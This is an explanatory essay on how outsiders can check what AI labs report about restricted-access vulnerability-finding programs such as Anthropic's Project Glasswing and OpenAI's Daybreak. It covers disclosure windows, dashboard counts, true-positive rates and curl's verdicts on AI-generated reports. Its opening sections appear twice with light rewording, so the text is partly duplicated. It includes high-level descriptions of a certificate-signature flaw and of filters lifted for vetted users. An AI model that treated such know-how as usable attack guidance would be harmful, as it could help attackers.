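# How Outsiders Can Check What AI Labs Report About Restricted-Access Safety Programs

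## Closed AI safety programs and the claims labs make about them

In a restricted-access program, an AI lab (a company that develops AI models) gives a model or safety tool only to parties it has approved. In the best-known programs, which concern software security, approved companies and researchers use the model to find and fix software flaws before attackers can exploit them. The public has no access to the model in that form and may not learn for months where the flaws were. It has to rely on the lab's own reports of how many flaws the participants found, how serious they were and how many now have a fix. Outsiders can check only some of these reports, depending largely on what the lab discloses along with its figures.

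Labs restrict access because a model that can find a security flaw for the people who will repair it can also find it for an attacker. Anthropic gave this explanation in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), and its generally available models block most cyber work for the same reason. The blocks also hinder defenders, many of whom were facing high refusal rates across the leading models by the summer, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). As a compromise, labs remove the filters for people they have vetted and keep them for everyone else. This gives the labs a good deal of power, since they now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) notes. A lab that sells such access gains when the results look impressive, which is one reason to want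 the results checked.

### Project Glasswing and Daybreak

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 around Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model. The company said in its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. It named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It pledged up to $100 million in usage credits and promised a public report within 90 days. It did not plan to make the model generally available, and said it first needed safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs of models this capable.

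Glasswing includes two kinds of work, which reports about it often confuse. The partners scan their own systems and the open-source code they rely on. Anthropic separately scans open-source software and reports what it finds to the software's maintainers. Anthropic's public dashboard tracks only this second kind of work.

In June the program grew. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 further organizations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, each of which had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model. Then on 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had until then lifted some safeguards on less capable models for vetted security professionals. The merged program has three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out:

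- Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis. Individuals can apply as well as organizations, and they must prove their identity.
- Red Team Access adds authorized attacks on systems to test them. Only organizations can apply, for up to 75 users each.
- Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews every applicant together with the US government and allows up to 25 users.

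Existing Glasswing members moved into the Specialized tier. Two days after the merger, Anthropic (2026) conceded that although the partners had found many vulnerabilities, they had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

OpenAI launched its program, Daybreak, on 11 May 2026. Tech Edition's *OpenAI launches Daybreak cybersecurity initiative to rival Anthropic's Project Glasswing* listed three initial levels: the ordinary GPT-5.5, a version with "trusted access" for defensive work, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialist tasks such as authorized penetration testing. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers introduced on 10 August. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models without OpenAI's usual filters, and Daybreak Red offers models trained specially for security work.

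The second tier exists because a model trained to refuse certain requests can still refuse them after the filters are removed. In an internal OpenAI evaluation of advanced requests, such as getting around a login check, the general model GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 2.0% even under Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model, complied with 95.0%. OpenAI controls entry through identity checks, monitoring and limits on approved use. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces by early September.

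### One flaw, from discovery to patch

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to do harm. A maintainer is the person or team responsible for a piece of software and its fixes. One vulnerability that Anthropic reported this spring shows how maintainers learn of a flaw and what the public can see of that process.

*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, describes a flaw in wolfSSL, an open-source cryptography library that billions of devices use. A website proves its identity with a certificate that a trusted authority has signed. To check the signature, software condenses the certificate into a short fingerprint and then tests the signature against it. In wolfSSL, a field inside the certificate determined how the library computed the fingerprint, and the library never checked that this method fitted the signature test. An attacker could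 therefore make wolfSSL skip the fingerprint. The signature then no longer depended on the certificate's contents, and the attacker could pass off a fake site as a bank's.

A candidate is a possible vulnerability in a model's output that nobody has checked yet. Models produce many candidates, and some are wrong. Triage means checking whether a candidate is a real flaw and how severe it is. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to do most of the triage. They try to reproduce the problem, rate it and write a report for the maintainer. Anthropic also sends some findings directly to maintainers without that independent check. Anthropic's own security team triaged the wolfSSL flaw, which has no rating from an outside firm.

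Anthropic reported the flaw to wolfSSL privately. Telling the maintainer first and publishing the details later is called coordinated disclosure, and the time in between is the disclosure window. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a window of 90 days for reports made before 2027. According to *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*, Anthropic's public page for this finding, Anthropic logged and reported the flaw on 26 March 2026, and wolfSSL acknowledged the report the same day. wolfSSL fixed the flaw on 8 April in version 5.9.1 of the library. On 9 April wolfSSL (2026) published a record for it, CVE-2026-5194, in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which gives each vulnerability a public, numbered entry. Anthropic released its own analysis on 2 June, almost eight weeks after the patch.

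Severity ratings are low, medium, high, or critical. Claude and wolfSSL both rated this flaw critical, and wolfSSL scored it 9.3 out of 10 in the CVE record. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SB4PHA43 · wolfssl/wolfssl* shows that they disagreed about another wolfSSL flaw, in which the library reused a number that should be fresh for every encrypted message. Claude and Calif, the outside firm that triaged the flaw, rated it high, while the maintainer rated it medium. That flaw also has a GitHub Security Advisory (GHSA), a notice with its own identifier on the site where many open-source projects keep their code. One flaw can have both a CVE and a GHSA identifier, so counting identifiers can overstate the number of flaws.

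A patch also protects only the users who install it. Half of all users could still be exposed months after its release, so releasing a fix does not by itself make the details of the flaw safe to publish.

### What makes a claim verifiable

A claim is verifiable if, supposing it were false, an outsider could show this using public information and reasonable effort. Anthropic's claim about the wolfSSL flaw meets this definition. If Anthropic had invented the flaw, there would be no patch in version 5.9.1 and no CVE record, and wolfSSL, which issued the record, would have had good reason to object. Nobody outside the two organizations could have checked the claim on 26 March, so it only became verifiable during the next two weeks.

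OpenAI's August announcement contains both claims that outsiders can check and claims that they can't reasonably check. The company said that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found two flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and that Google had fixed the problem and assigned it CVE-2026-15903, a number readers can look up. OpenAI also said that the model had found over 400 vulnerabilities in the kernel, or core, of "a popular operating system", without naming the system. If the true figure were 40, outsiders would have to search several kernels from end to end to find out, which is more effort than can reasonably be expected.

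A lab can be transparent, meaning that it publishes a lot, and trusted by its readers without its claims being verifiable. OpenAI publishes its refusal figures with an explanation and sample prompts, which is more than many companies offer. But the evaluation is internal, and outsiders cannot rerun it on the full set of requests to check the 95.0% figure. Anthropic reports that one partner bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. Many readers will believe this, and they may well be right, but they are relying on Anthropic's reputation because the report doesn't name the bank. Outsiders can check the Chrome flaw whether or not they trust OpenAI.

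Nor does the definition sort true claims from false ones. It says whether a false one would come to light.

A claim is harder to check when its number is accurate but its unit is misleading. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported on its dashboard that it had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities across 680 open-source projects. According to a diagram on the same page, outside firms had reviewed 1,862 of the reports before they went to maintainers. Anthropic had sent the other 3,225 directly, and it warns that these may contain false positives. The total is therefore a count of findings. A finding is a lab's record of one reported flaw, at any stage of checking, and some findings may turn out not to be vulnerabilities.

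Whether outsiders can verify Anthropic's figure of 5,087 depends on whether it is taken to mean reports sent to maintainers or real flaws disclosed to them. Outsiders can partly test the number of reports by counting entries in the list Anthropic publishes, though this only compares one Anthropic record with another. To test the number of real flaws, someone would have to examine the 3,225 unreviewed reports, and the public does not yet know what most of them concern. Anthropic printed the breakdown on the same page as the figure, so a careful reader there can notice the difference, but someone who saw only the headline figure in a news story could not.

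### Six kinds of claim

Labs make several kinds of claim about these programs, and evidence that settles one often does nothing for the next.

- Existence: a particular finding is real and the lab reported it. The Chrome flaw is an example. Such claims are the easiest to check once a public record exists.
- Count: there are so many findings. The 400 kernel flaws belong here. To test a count, an outsider needs a unit and some way to get at the individual items.
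- Quality: the findings are mostly correct, or mostly severe. Cloudflare, a Glasswing partner that runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs with a false positive rate that its team considers better than that of human testers. Anthropic passed this on without giving the rate or the human one.
- Completeness: the lab has left nothing out. Anthropic says that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, notes that the figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, and that fewer than half of those disclosed how many flaws they had patched. "At least" is an honest way to put it. It also leaves a reader unable to say what share of the flaws now have a fix.
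- Credit: this model, or this program, deserves the credit for the result.
- Conduct: the lab ran the program as it says it did. This takes in who had access and what went wrong. OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.6-Cyber had no part in the exploitation of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is a claim about conduct. So is Anthropic's statement that new partners must meet its security requirements.

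The public record confirms that the certificate flaw exists, but not that Claude found it. In its CVE record for the flaw, wolfSSL named the finder as "Nicholas Carlini from Anthropic", and the release notes carried by Openwall (2026) include thanks to the same person. Neither text mentions a model or Project Glasswing. This is compatible with Anthropic's account, in which Claude discovered the flaw and a staff member reported it.

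Comparisons between models are also hard to interpret when the effort behind them may have differed. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. The increase is evidence that the newer model is better if Mozilla searched about as hard both times, but any additional people or computing the second time would explain part of it.

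### Withheld details and the "trust us" objection

Anthropic's May update explained why it was withholding details. By convention, the software industry waits 90 days after discovering a flaw to publish it, or about 45 days after a patch if one is released sooner, so that users can update before attackers learn about it. A lab that follows this convention will always have found more flaws than it can publish. Published flaws are therefore a "lagging indicator" of what the models can do. In the meantime, Anthropic gave totals and a few examples, with much more detail to follow once patches were widely used. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) also provides for reporting flaws to vendors and maintainers.

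Bruce Schneier, a security expert, observed on 8 June that almost none of the many vulnerabilities reported in the update had a patch. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found "something fishy about the data" that he could not explain. He thought it was a big problem that Anthropic would not release details and in effect told the public "trust us". He also rejected the common belief that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

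Anthropic had explained the missing patches by saying that most reports were still early in their 90 days, that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and that many were so overloaded that a few had asked the company to slow down. All of this is plausible, but in June an outsider could test very little of it, and I think that was Schneier's point.

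## Closed AI safety programs and the claims labs make about them

In a restricted-access program, an AI lab gives a model or safety tool only to parties it has approved. The best-known programs concern software security. Approved companies and researchers use the model to find and fix software flaws before attackers can exploit them. The public can't use the model in that form and may wait months to learn where the flaws were. It has to rely on the lab's reports of how many flaws the participants found, how serious they were and how many now have a fix. Outsiders can check some of these reports, depending largely on what the lab discloses along with its figures.

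Labs restrict access because a model that can find a security flaw for the people who will repair it can also find it for an attacker. Anthropic gave this reason in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), and its generally available models block most cyber work for the same reason. The blocks also hinder defenders, many of whom were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models by the summer, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). As a compromise, labs lift the filters for people they have vetted and keep them on for everyone else. AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) pointed out, and this gives them a good deal of power. A lab that sells such access benefits when the results look impressive, which is one reason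 for outsiders to check them.

### Project Glasswing and Daybreak

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 around Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model. The launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), said that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It pledged up to $100 million in usage credits and promised a public report within 90 days. It did not plan to release the model generally, and said it first needed safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs of models this capable.

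This heading covers two scanning efforts that are easy to confuse. The partners scan their own systems and the open-source code they rely on, while Anthropic scans open-source software and reports what it finds to the maintainers. Anthropic's public dashboard tracks only Anthropic's scanning.

In June the program grew. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 further organizations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, each of which had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model. Then on 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had until then lifted some safeguards on less capable models for vetted security professionals. The merged program has three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out:

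- Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis. Individuals can apply as well as organizations, and they must prove their identity.
- Red Team Access adds authorized attacks on systems to test them. Only organizations can apply, for up to 75 users each.
- Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews every applicant together with the US government and allows up to 25 users.

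Existing Glasswing members moved into the Specialized tier. Two days after the merger, Anthropic (2026) conceded that the partners had found many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

OpenAI launched its program, Daybreak, on 11 May 2026. Tech Edition's *OpenAI launches Daybreak cybersecurity initiative to rival Anthropic's Project Glasswing* listed three initial levels: the ordinary GPT-5.5, a version with "trusted access" for defensive work, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialist tasks such as authorized penetration testing. On 10 August, OpenAI introduced two tiers in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models without the filters that OpenAI normally places around them, and Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for security work.

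The Red tier exists because a model trained to refuse requests can still refuse them after the filters are removed. In an internal OpenAI evaluation of advanced requests, such as getting around a login check, the general model GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 2.0% even under Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model, complied with 95.0%. OpenAI controls entry through identity checks, monitoring and limits on approved use. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces by early September.

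### One flaw, from discovery to patch

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use to do harm. A maintainer is the person or team responsible for a piece of software and its fixes. One vulnerability that Anthropic reported in spring 2026 shows the process from discovery to repair, and how much of it the public can see.

Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes a flaw in wolfSSL, an open-source cryptography library that billions of devices use. A website proves its identity with a certificate that a trusted authority has signed. To check the signature, software condenses the certificate into a short fingerprint and tests the signature against it. In wolfSSL, a field in the certificate determined how the library made the fingerprint, but the library never checked that this choice fitted the kind of signature. An attacker could therefore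 make wolfSSL skip the fingerprint, so that the signature no longer depended on the certificate's contents, and pass off a fake site as a bank's.

When a model first reports something like this, it is a candidate, meaning a possible vulnerability that nobody has checked yet. Models produce many candidates, and some are wrong. Triage means checking whether a candidate is a real flaw and how severe it is. Anthropic has engaged six outside security firms to do much of this work. They try to reproduce the problem, rate its severity and write a report for the maintainer. Anthropic also sends some findings directly to maintainers without that independent check. Anthropic's own security team triaged the wolfSSL flaw, and no outside firm has rated it.

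Anthropic reported the flaw to wolfSSL privately, following the practice of coordinated disclosure, in which researchers tell the maintainer first and publish the details later. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* limits the time in between, called the disclosure window, to 90 days for reports made before 2027. According to *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*, Anthropic's public page for this finding, Anthropic logged and reported the flaw on 26 March 2026, and wolfSSL acknowledged the report the same day. The fix followed on 8 April, in version 5.9.1 of the library. On 9 April wolfSSL (2026) published the flaw's CVE record, CVE-2026-5194, which is its numbered entry in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list. Anthropic released its own analysis on 2 June, almost eight weeks after the patch.

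Severity ratings are low, medium, high or critical. Claude and wolfSSL both rated this flaw critical, and wolfSSL scored it 9.3 out of 10 in the CVE record. They do not always agree. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SB4PHA43 · wolfssl/wolfssl* describes another flaw, in which the library reused a number that should be fresh for every encrypted message. Claude and Calif, the outside firm that triaged it, rated it high, while the maintainer rated it medium. That flaw also has a GitHub Security Advisory (GHSA), a notice with its own identifier on the code-hosting site. One flaw can have both a CVE and a GHSA identifier, so adding up identifiers does not give the number of flaws.

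A patch protects only those who install it. Many users may still be running the old version months after the maintainer releases the new one, and the details of the flaw remain as dangerous to them as before.

### What makes a claim verifiable

A claim is verifiable if an outsider could use public information and reasonable effort to show it was false, if it were false. Anthropic's claim about the wolfSSL flaw meets this test because, if Anthropic had invented the flaw, there would be no patch in version 5.9.1 and no CVE record. Anyone can check for both, and the record comes from wolfSSL, not from Anthropic. Nobody outside the two organizations could have checked on 26 March, so the claim became verifiable only two weeks later.

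OpenAI's August announcement contains both sorts of claim. The company said that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found two flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and that Google had issued a fix under the number CVE-2026-15903. A reader can look that number up. OpenAI also said that the model had found over 400 vulnerabilities in the kernel, or core, of "a popular operating system", without naming the system. If the true figure were 40, an outsider could find out only by searching several kernels from end to end, which would take more than reasonable effort.

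A lab can be transparent, in the sense of publishing a lot, without making its claims verifiable. OpenAI publishes its refusal figures with an explanation and sample prompts, but the evaluation is internal, and outsiders cannot rerun it on the full set of requests to check the 95.0% figure. A claim can also be trusted without being verifiable. Anthropic reports that a partner bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. Many readers will believe this, and they may well be right to, but they have to rely on Anthropic's reputation because the company does not name the bank. Outsiders can check the Chrome flaw without trusting OpenAI.

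A verifiable claim can still be false, of course, and an unverifiable one true. What changes is whether anyone would find out.

A claim is harder to check when its number is accurate but its unit is misleading. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported on its dashboard that it had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities across 680 open-source projects. According to a diagram on the same page, outside firms had reviewed 1,862 of the reports before they went to maintainers. Anthropic had sent the other 3,225 directly, and it warns that these may contain false positives. The total therefore counts findings. A finding is one entry in a lab's records for one reported flaw, at any stage of checking, and some findings may turn out not to be vulnerabilities.

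Whether outsiders can verify Anthropic's figure of 5,087 depends on whether it is taken to mean reports sent to maintainers or real flaws disclosed to them. An outsider can partly test the number of reports by counting entries in the list that Anthropic publishes, though this only compares one Anthropic record with another. To test the number of real flaws, someone would have to examine the 3,225 unreviewed reports, and the public does not yet know what most of them concern. Anthropic printed the breakdown on the same page, so a careful reader can see that not all the reports are confirmed flaws, but someone who saw only the headline figure in a news story could not.

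### Six kinds of claim

Labs make six kinds of claim about these programs, and evidence that settles one often does nothing for another.

- Existence: a particular finding is real and the lab reported it. The Chrome flaw is an example. Such claims are the easiest to check once a public record exists.
- Count: there are so many findings. The 400 kernel flaws belong here. To test a count, an outsider needs a unit and some way to get at the individual items.
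- Quality: the findings are mostly correct, or mostly severe. Cloudflare, a Glasswing partner that runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs with a false positive rate that its team considers better than that of human testers. Anthropic passed this on without giving either rate.
- Completeness: the lab has left nothing out. Anthropic says that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, notes that the figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, and that fewer than half of those disclosed how many flaws they had patched. "At least" is an honest way to put it. It also leaves a reader unable to say how much is missing.
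- Credit: this model, or this program, deserves the credit for the result.
- Conduct: the lab ran the program as it says it did. This takes in who had access and what went wrong. OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.6-Cyber had no part in the exploitation of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is a claim about conduct. So is Anthropic's statement that new partners must meet its security requirements.

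A public record can confirm that a flaw exists without showing that an AI model found it. In its CVE record for the certificate flaw, wolfSSL credited "Nicholas Carlini from Anthropic", and the release notes carried by Openwall (2026) also credit Carlini. Neither text mentions a model or Project Glasswing. This is compatible with Anthropic's account that Claude discovered the flaw, but an outsider could not confirm Claude's part from the CVE record.

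Comparisons between models are also hard to interpret when the effort put into each test may have differed. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. This suggests the newer model is better at finding vulnerabilities if Mozilla searched about as hard both times, but any extra people or computing used in the second search would explain part of the increase.

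### Withheld details and the "trust us" objection

In the May update, Anthropic explained why it was withholding details. The software industry's convention is to wait 90 days after discovering a flaw before publishing it, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner, so that users can update before attackers learn about the flaw. A lab that follows this convention will usually have found more flaws than it can publish, so published flaws are a "lagging indicator" of what the models can do. Anthropic gave totals and a few examples, and said it would provide much more detail once patches were in wide use.

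In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) observed on 8 June that almost none of the many vulnerabilities in the update had a patch. He found "something fishy about the data" that he could not explain, and thought it a big problem that Anthropic would not release details and in effect told the public "trust us". He also said the common belief that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do is untrue. A reader fairly objected under the post that Schneier could not know this either without the data Anthropic had withheld.

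Anthropic had explained the missing patches by saying that most reports were still early in their 90 days, that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and that several maintainers were so short of capacity that some had asked the company to slow down. All of this is plausible, but in June an outsider could test very little of it. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, tried to, and noted that Anthropic claimed 88 published advisories while the dashboard had shown 27 fixed vulnerabilities for nearly three weeks. Advisories and fixed flaws are different units, so both numbers could be right, but nobody outside the company could reconcile them.

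Besides the danger to users, confidentiality agreements also limited what Glasswing partners could disclose. Tech Brew reports that the partners had asked for these agreements themselves. Anthropic loosened them in May so that partners could share findings outside the program. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that financial regulators had privately pressed for this change.

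Safety is a strong reason to withhold the location and workings of a flaw that has no patch. It is a much weaker reason to withhold how a count was defined, how many partners answered a survey, or details of a flaw that most users have already patched, and Schneier's objection is strongest in these cases. Anthropic has since published ratings and dates for dozens of individual open-source flaws. The public still sees mostly totals for the partners' findings, which are far more numerous.

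## Counts: what is counted, by whose judgement, and out of what total

Labs describe these programs mostly in counts. To check a count, an outsider has to know what was counted, who decided that each item belonged, and what total the items came from. The total, or denominator, is easy to get wrong even with good data. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* said that Anthropic had scanned 281 open-source projects. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 and sent reports to 281. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, wrote that 4,866 findings, almost 13% of 5,276 relevant ones, had gone to maintainers. But 4,866 is 92% of 5,276. The 13% is its share of the 37,966 candidates that Claude had produced by then. Readers can catch both errors because Anthropic publishes a figure for each stage of its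 process.

### Anthropic's dashboard, stage by stage

The table compares the first version of Anthropic's dashboard, of 22 May 2026, with the version of 2 November.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November | Whose judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | Claude's |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | Anthropic's, in passing them on |
| Judged valid | 1,726 | 6,009 | The firms' |
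| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 | The firms' and Anthropic's |
| Reported directly, possibly including false positives | 1,129 | 3,225 | Claude's and Anthropic's |
| Total reported | 1,596 | 5,087 | Mixed |
| Acknowledged | 1,451 | 3,635 | None: the maintainer has replied |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | Maintainers', as far as Anthropic knows |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts every distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis from Claude as a candidate, and nobody else has looked at most of them. By 2 November the firms had reviewed 17%, up from 8% in May, but new candidates were arriving faster than the firms could review them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), published on 8 October, gave totals of over 29,000 candidates and about 6,000 reviewed. Less than four weeks later, there were almost 9,000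 more candidates and only a few hundred more reviews.

The largest drop after that is from the 6,009 findings the firms had judged valid to the 1,862 reviewed findings Anthropic had sent to maintainers. Anthropic says that it and the firms lack the capacity to report everything they have confirmed. Some of the other 4,147 must also be flaws that somebody else had already reported, since the firms' total includes those, but Anthropic doesn't say how many. So maintainers have not yet had a chance to disagree with the firms about roughly two thirds of the "valid" findings.

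When Anthropic wrote in May that it had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities, it meant it had told the maintainers, not the public. "Acknowledged" means only that a maintainer has responded, perhaps to say the report is wrong. The share of reports with a response fell from 91% in May to 71% in November. Anthropic attributes the number of acknowledged reports partly to the heavier load of security reports maintainers now face.

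Some definitions changed between the two dates, so the columns are not quite comparable. In May, Anthropic counted only what Mythos Preview had found. The November totals include findings from other Claude models, which may account for part of the increase. In May, Anthropic said it sent unreviewed findings to maintainers who had asked for them. By November it had dropped "at their request" from the label, and its explanation gave such requests as one reason for direct reporting, apparently not the only one. A reader who saw only the rise from 1,129 to 3,225 would miss that change in policy.

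Even the patch count requires some investigation. Maintainers release some patches without an advisory, so Anthropic uses Claude to search for them, and it said in May that it was probably still undercounting. It counts a patch only if it came after the report, which is sensible, though such a patch may still have had another cause.

### Why three totals fell in November

Three of Anthropic's running totals fell between 2 October and 2 November: total reported, acknowledged, and reported directly. Anthropic explained that it had stopped counting many reported findings because they duplicated its other findings. It also stopped counting some findings it had withdrawn.

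Outsiders can see the scale of this correction in the ledger because Anthropic never removes a commitment hash, so a duplicate stays listed with a new mark. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted two duplicates in early September and 1,654 in November. (A table in the article gives 1,670, but only 1,654 makes the ledger's categories add up to its 7,349 entries.) If nearly all of these duplicates had gone to maintainers, about one report in four had repeated another.

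Most of the new duplicates seem to have been unreviewed reports. The count of reports sent directly to maintainers fell, while the count of firm-reviewed reports did not. Poireault cites an earlier statement by Anthropic that it had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unverified reports, and the drop from that figure to 3,225 is about the number of new duplicates. Reviewers check whether two reports describe the same bug, so when Anthropic sent reports without review, it left that check to the maintainers.

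VulnCheck had warned that the longer Anthropic holds back its findings, the likelier it is that someone else will find and fix the flaws first. The warning is reasonable, but the duplicates on the ledger are not evidence for it, although VulnCheck took them as proof. A duplicate on the ledger is a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. When a finding matches a flaw that was already known, Anthropic may withdraw it or give it a "duplicate" verdict on its public page, which is different from the ledger's duplicate mark. Better evidence for the warning comes from an earlier post by VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), which found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

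### What the 94.2% covers

Anthropic's best-known quality figure is its true positive rate of 94.2%, which is the 6,009 findings judged valid divided by the 6,376 reviewed. The valid findings include flaws that turn out to have been reported before. They also include "won't fix" cases, in which the bug is real but the maintainer is unlikely to act, for example because the bug falls outside what the project tries to defend against. Anthropic says it counts both because the reviewing firms deliver their verdicts before a maintainer says whether the flaw matters, if a maintainer ever does. Anthropic also warns that the firms can be wrong in either direction and that their total is only one proxy for impact. It considers the number of patches a more reliable proxy, but a slow one.

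The rate shows only how often an outside firm that reviews one of Claude's findings agrees that something is really wrong. It doesn't show how many of the findings are new, or how many a maintainer would call a vulnerability.

VulnCheck asked how the true-positive rate could have risen from 90.8% to 94.2% while duplicates and withdrawals accumulated. The duplicates mostly would not have lowered the rate. Under Anthropic's definitions, a duplicate of a real bug counts as a true positive, and most of the duplicates that Anthropic marked in the autumn had gone out without review, so they were never among the 6,376 reviewed findings. The effect of the withdrawals is less clear, because the definitions don't specify whether a finding that a firm confirmed and Anthropic later retracted still counts among the 6,009 true positives.

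The 90.8% rate also can't be extended to the candidates that nobody has reviewed, because the firms mostly reviewed findings that Claude had rated as serious. Help Net Security reports that Echo, a software supply chain company, thought the 1,900 findings reviewed by May were unlikely to be a random sample. Anthropic's own numbers make this close to certain. Reviewers had by then assessed 1,752 findings that Claude rated high or critical, which would be about nine tenths of everything reviewed. Claude had given only 27% of all 23,019 candidates such a rating.

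### Forty-five reports to curl

In November a maintainer's verdicts on a whole batch of vulnerability reports became available. Curl is an open-source tool for transferring data over the internet, and billions of people use it indirectly. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes about the project's security work in unusual detail. In late October curl joined OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that scans open-source projects whose maintainers sign up. On 5 November the maintainers received an automated email reporting 45 security vulnerabilities.

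VulnCheck and Poireault both reported on the batch when curl had published 34 of the reports. At that point the maintainers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and that six were vulnerabilities of low severity, and nine were pending. VulnCheck wrote that this put Anthropic's true positive rate in question. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gave the verdicts on all 45 on 18 November:

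- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- 36 were real bugs but not vulnerabilities.
- 3 were not bugs.
- 1 was completely wrong. The suggested patch would have introduced the very vulnerability that the report warned about.

The curl results can't refute the 94.2%, because that figure describes a different population. No outside firm had vetted the curl reports. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page describes the service as a fast track for projects willing to receive reports that "have not undergone human review". The email also went out three days after the November dashboard, so none of the 45 is among its 5,087. And Claude had rated 44 of the 45 low and one medium, whereas the firms mostly see findings that Claude rates as serious.

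The results show how much the success rate depends on what is counted. Curl judged that 5 of Claude's 45 findings (11%) were vulnerabilities and 41 (91%) were real problems of any kind, including those 5. Anthropic's true positive rate includes real bugs that fall outside a project's threat model, so a firm that applied this definition generously could have given the batch a rate not far below the dashboard's 94.2%. A strict firm would have rejected many of the 36 real problems that were not vulnerabilities. Anthropic's email called all 45 findings "security vulnerabilities", which by curl's judgement was wrong for 40 of them.

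Stenberg concluded that the reports are of high quality but label far too many issues as vulnerabilities. In this batch, 80% of the reports were just bugs, compared with about 43% of those curl received earlier in 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, had already written that AI-assisted reports are now typically accurate, but that models, like human reporters, are bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability and at judging severity.

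A maintainer is not a neutral judge either. A finder gains from a high count, but an overworked maintainer gains from a low one, because every confirmed vulnerability means an advisory, a CVE record and work for everyone who ships curl. Curl has been getting stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, which lowers the share of reports it confirms. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) said the team was close to its limit and that he intended to turn down more reports of flaws that harm no real user.

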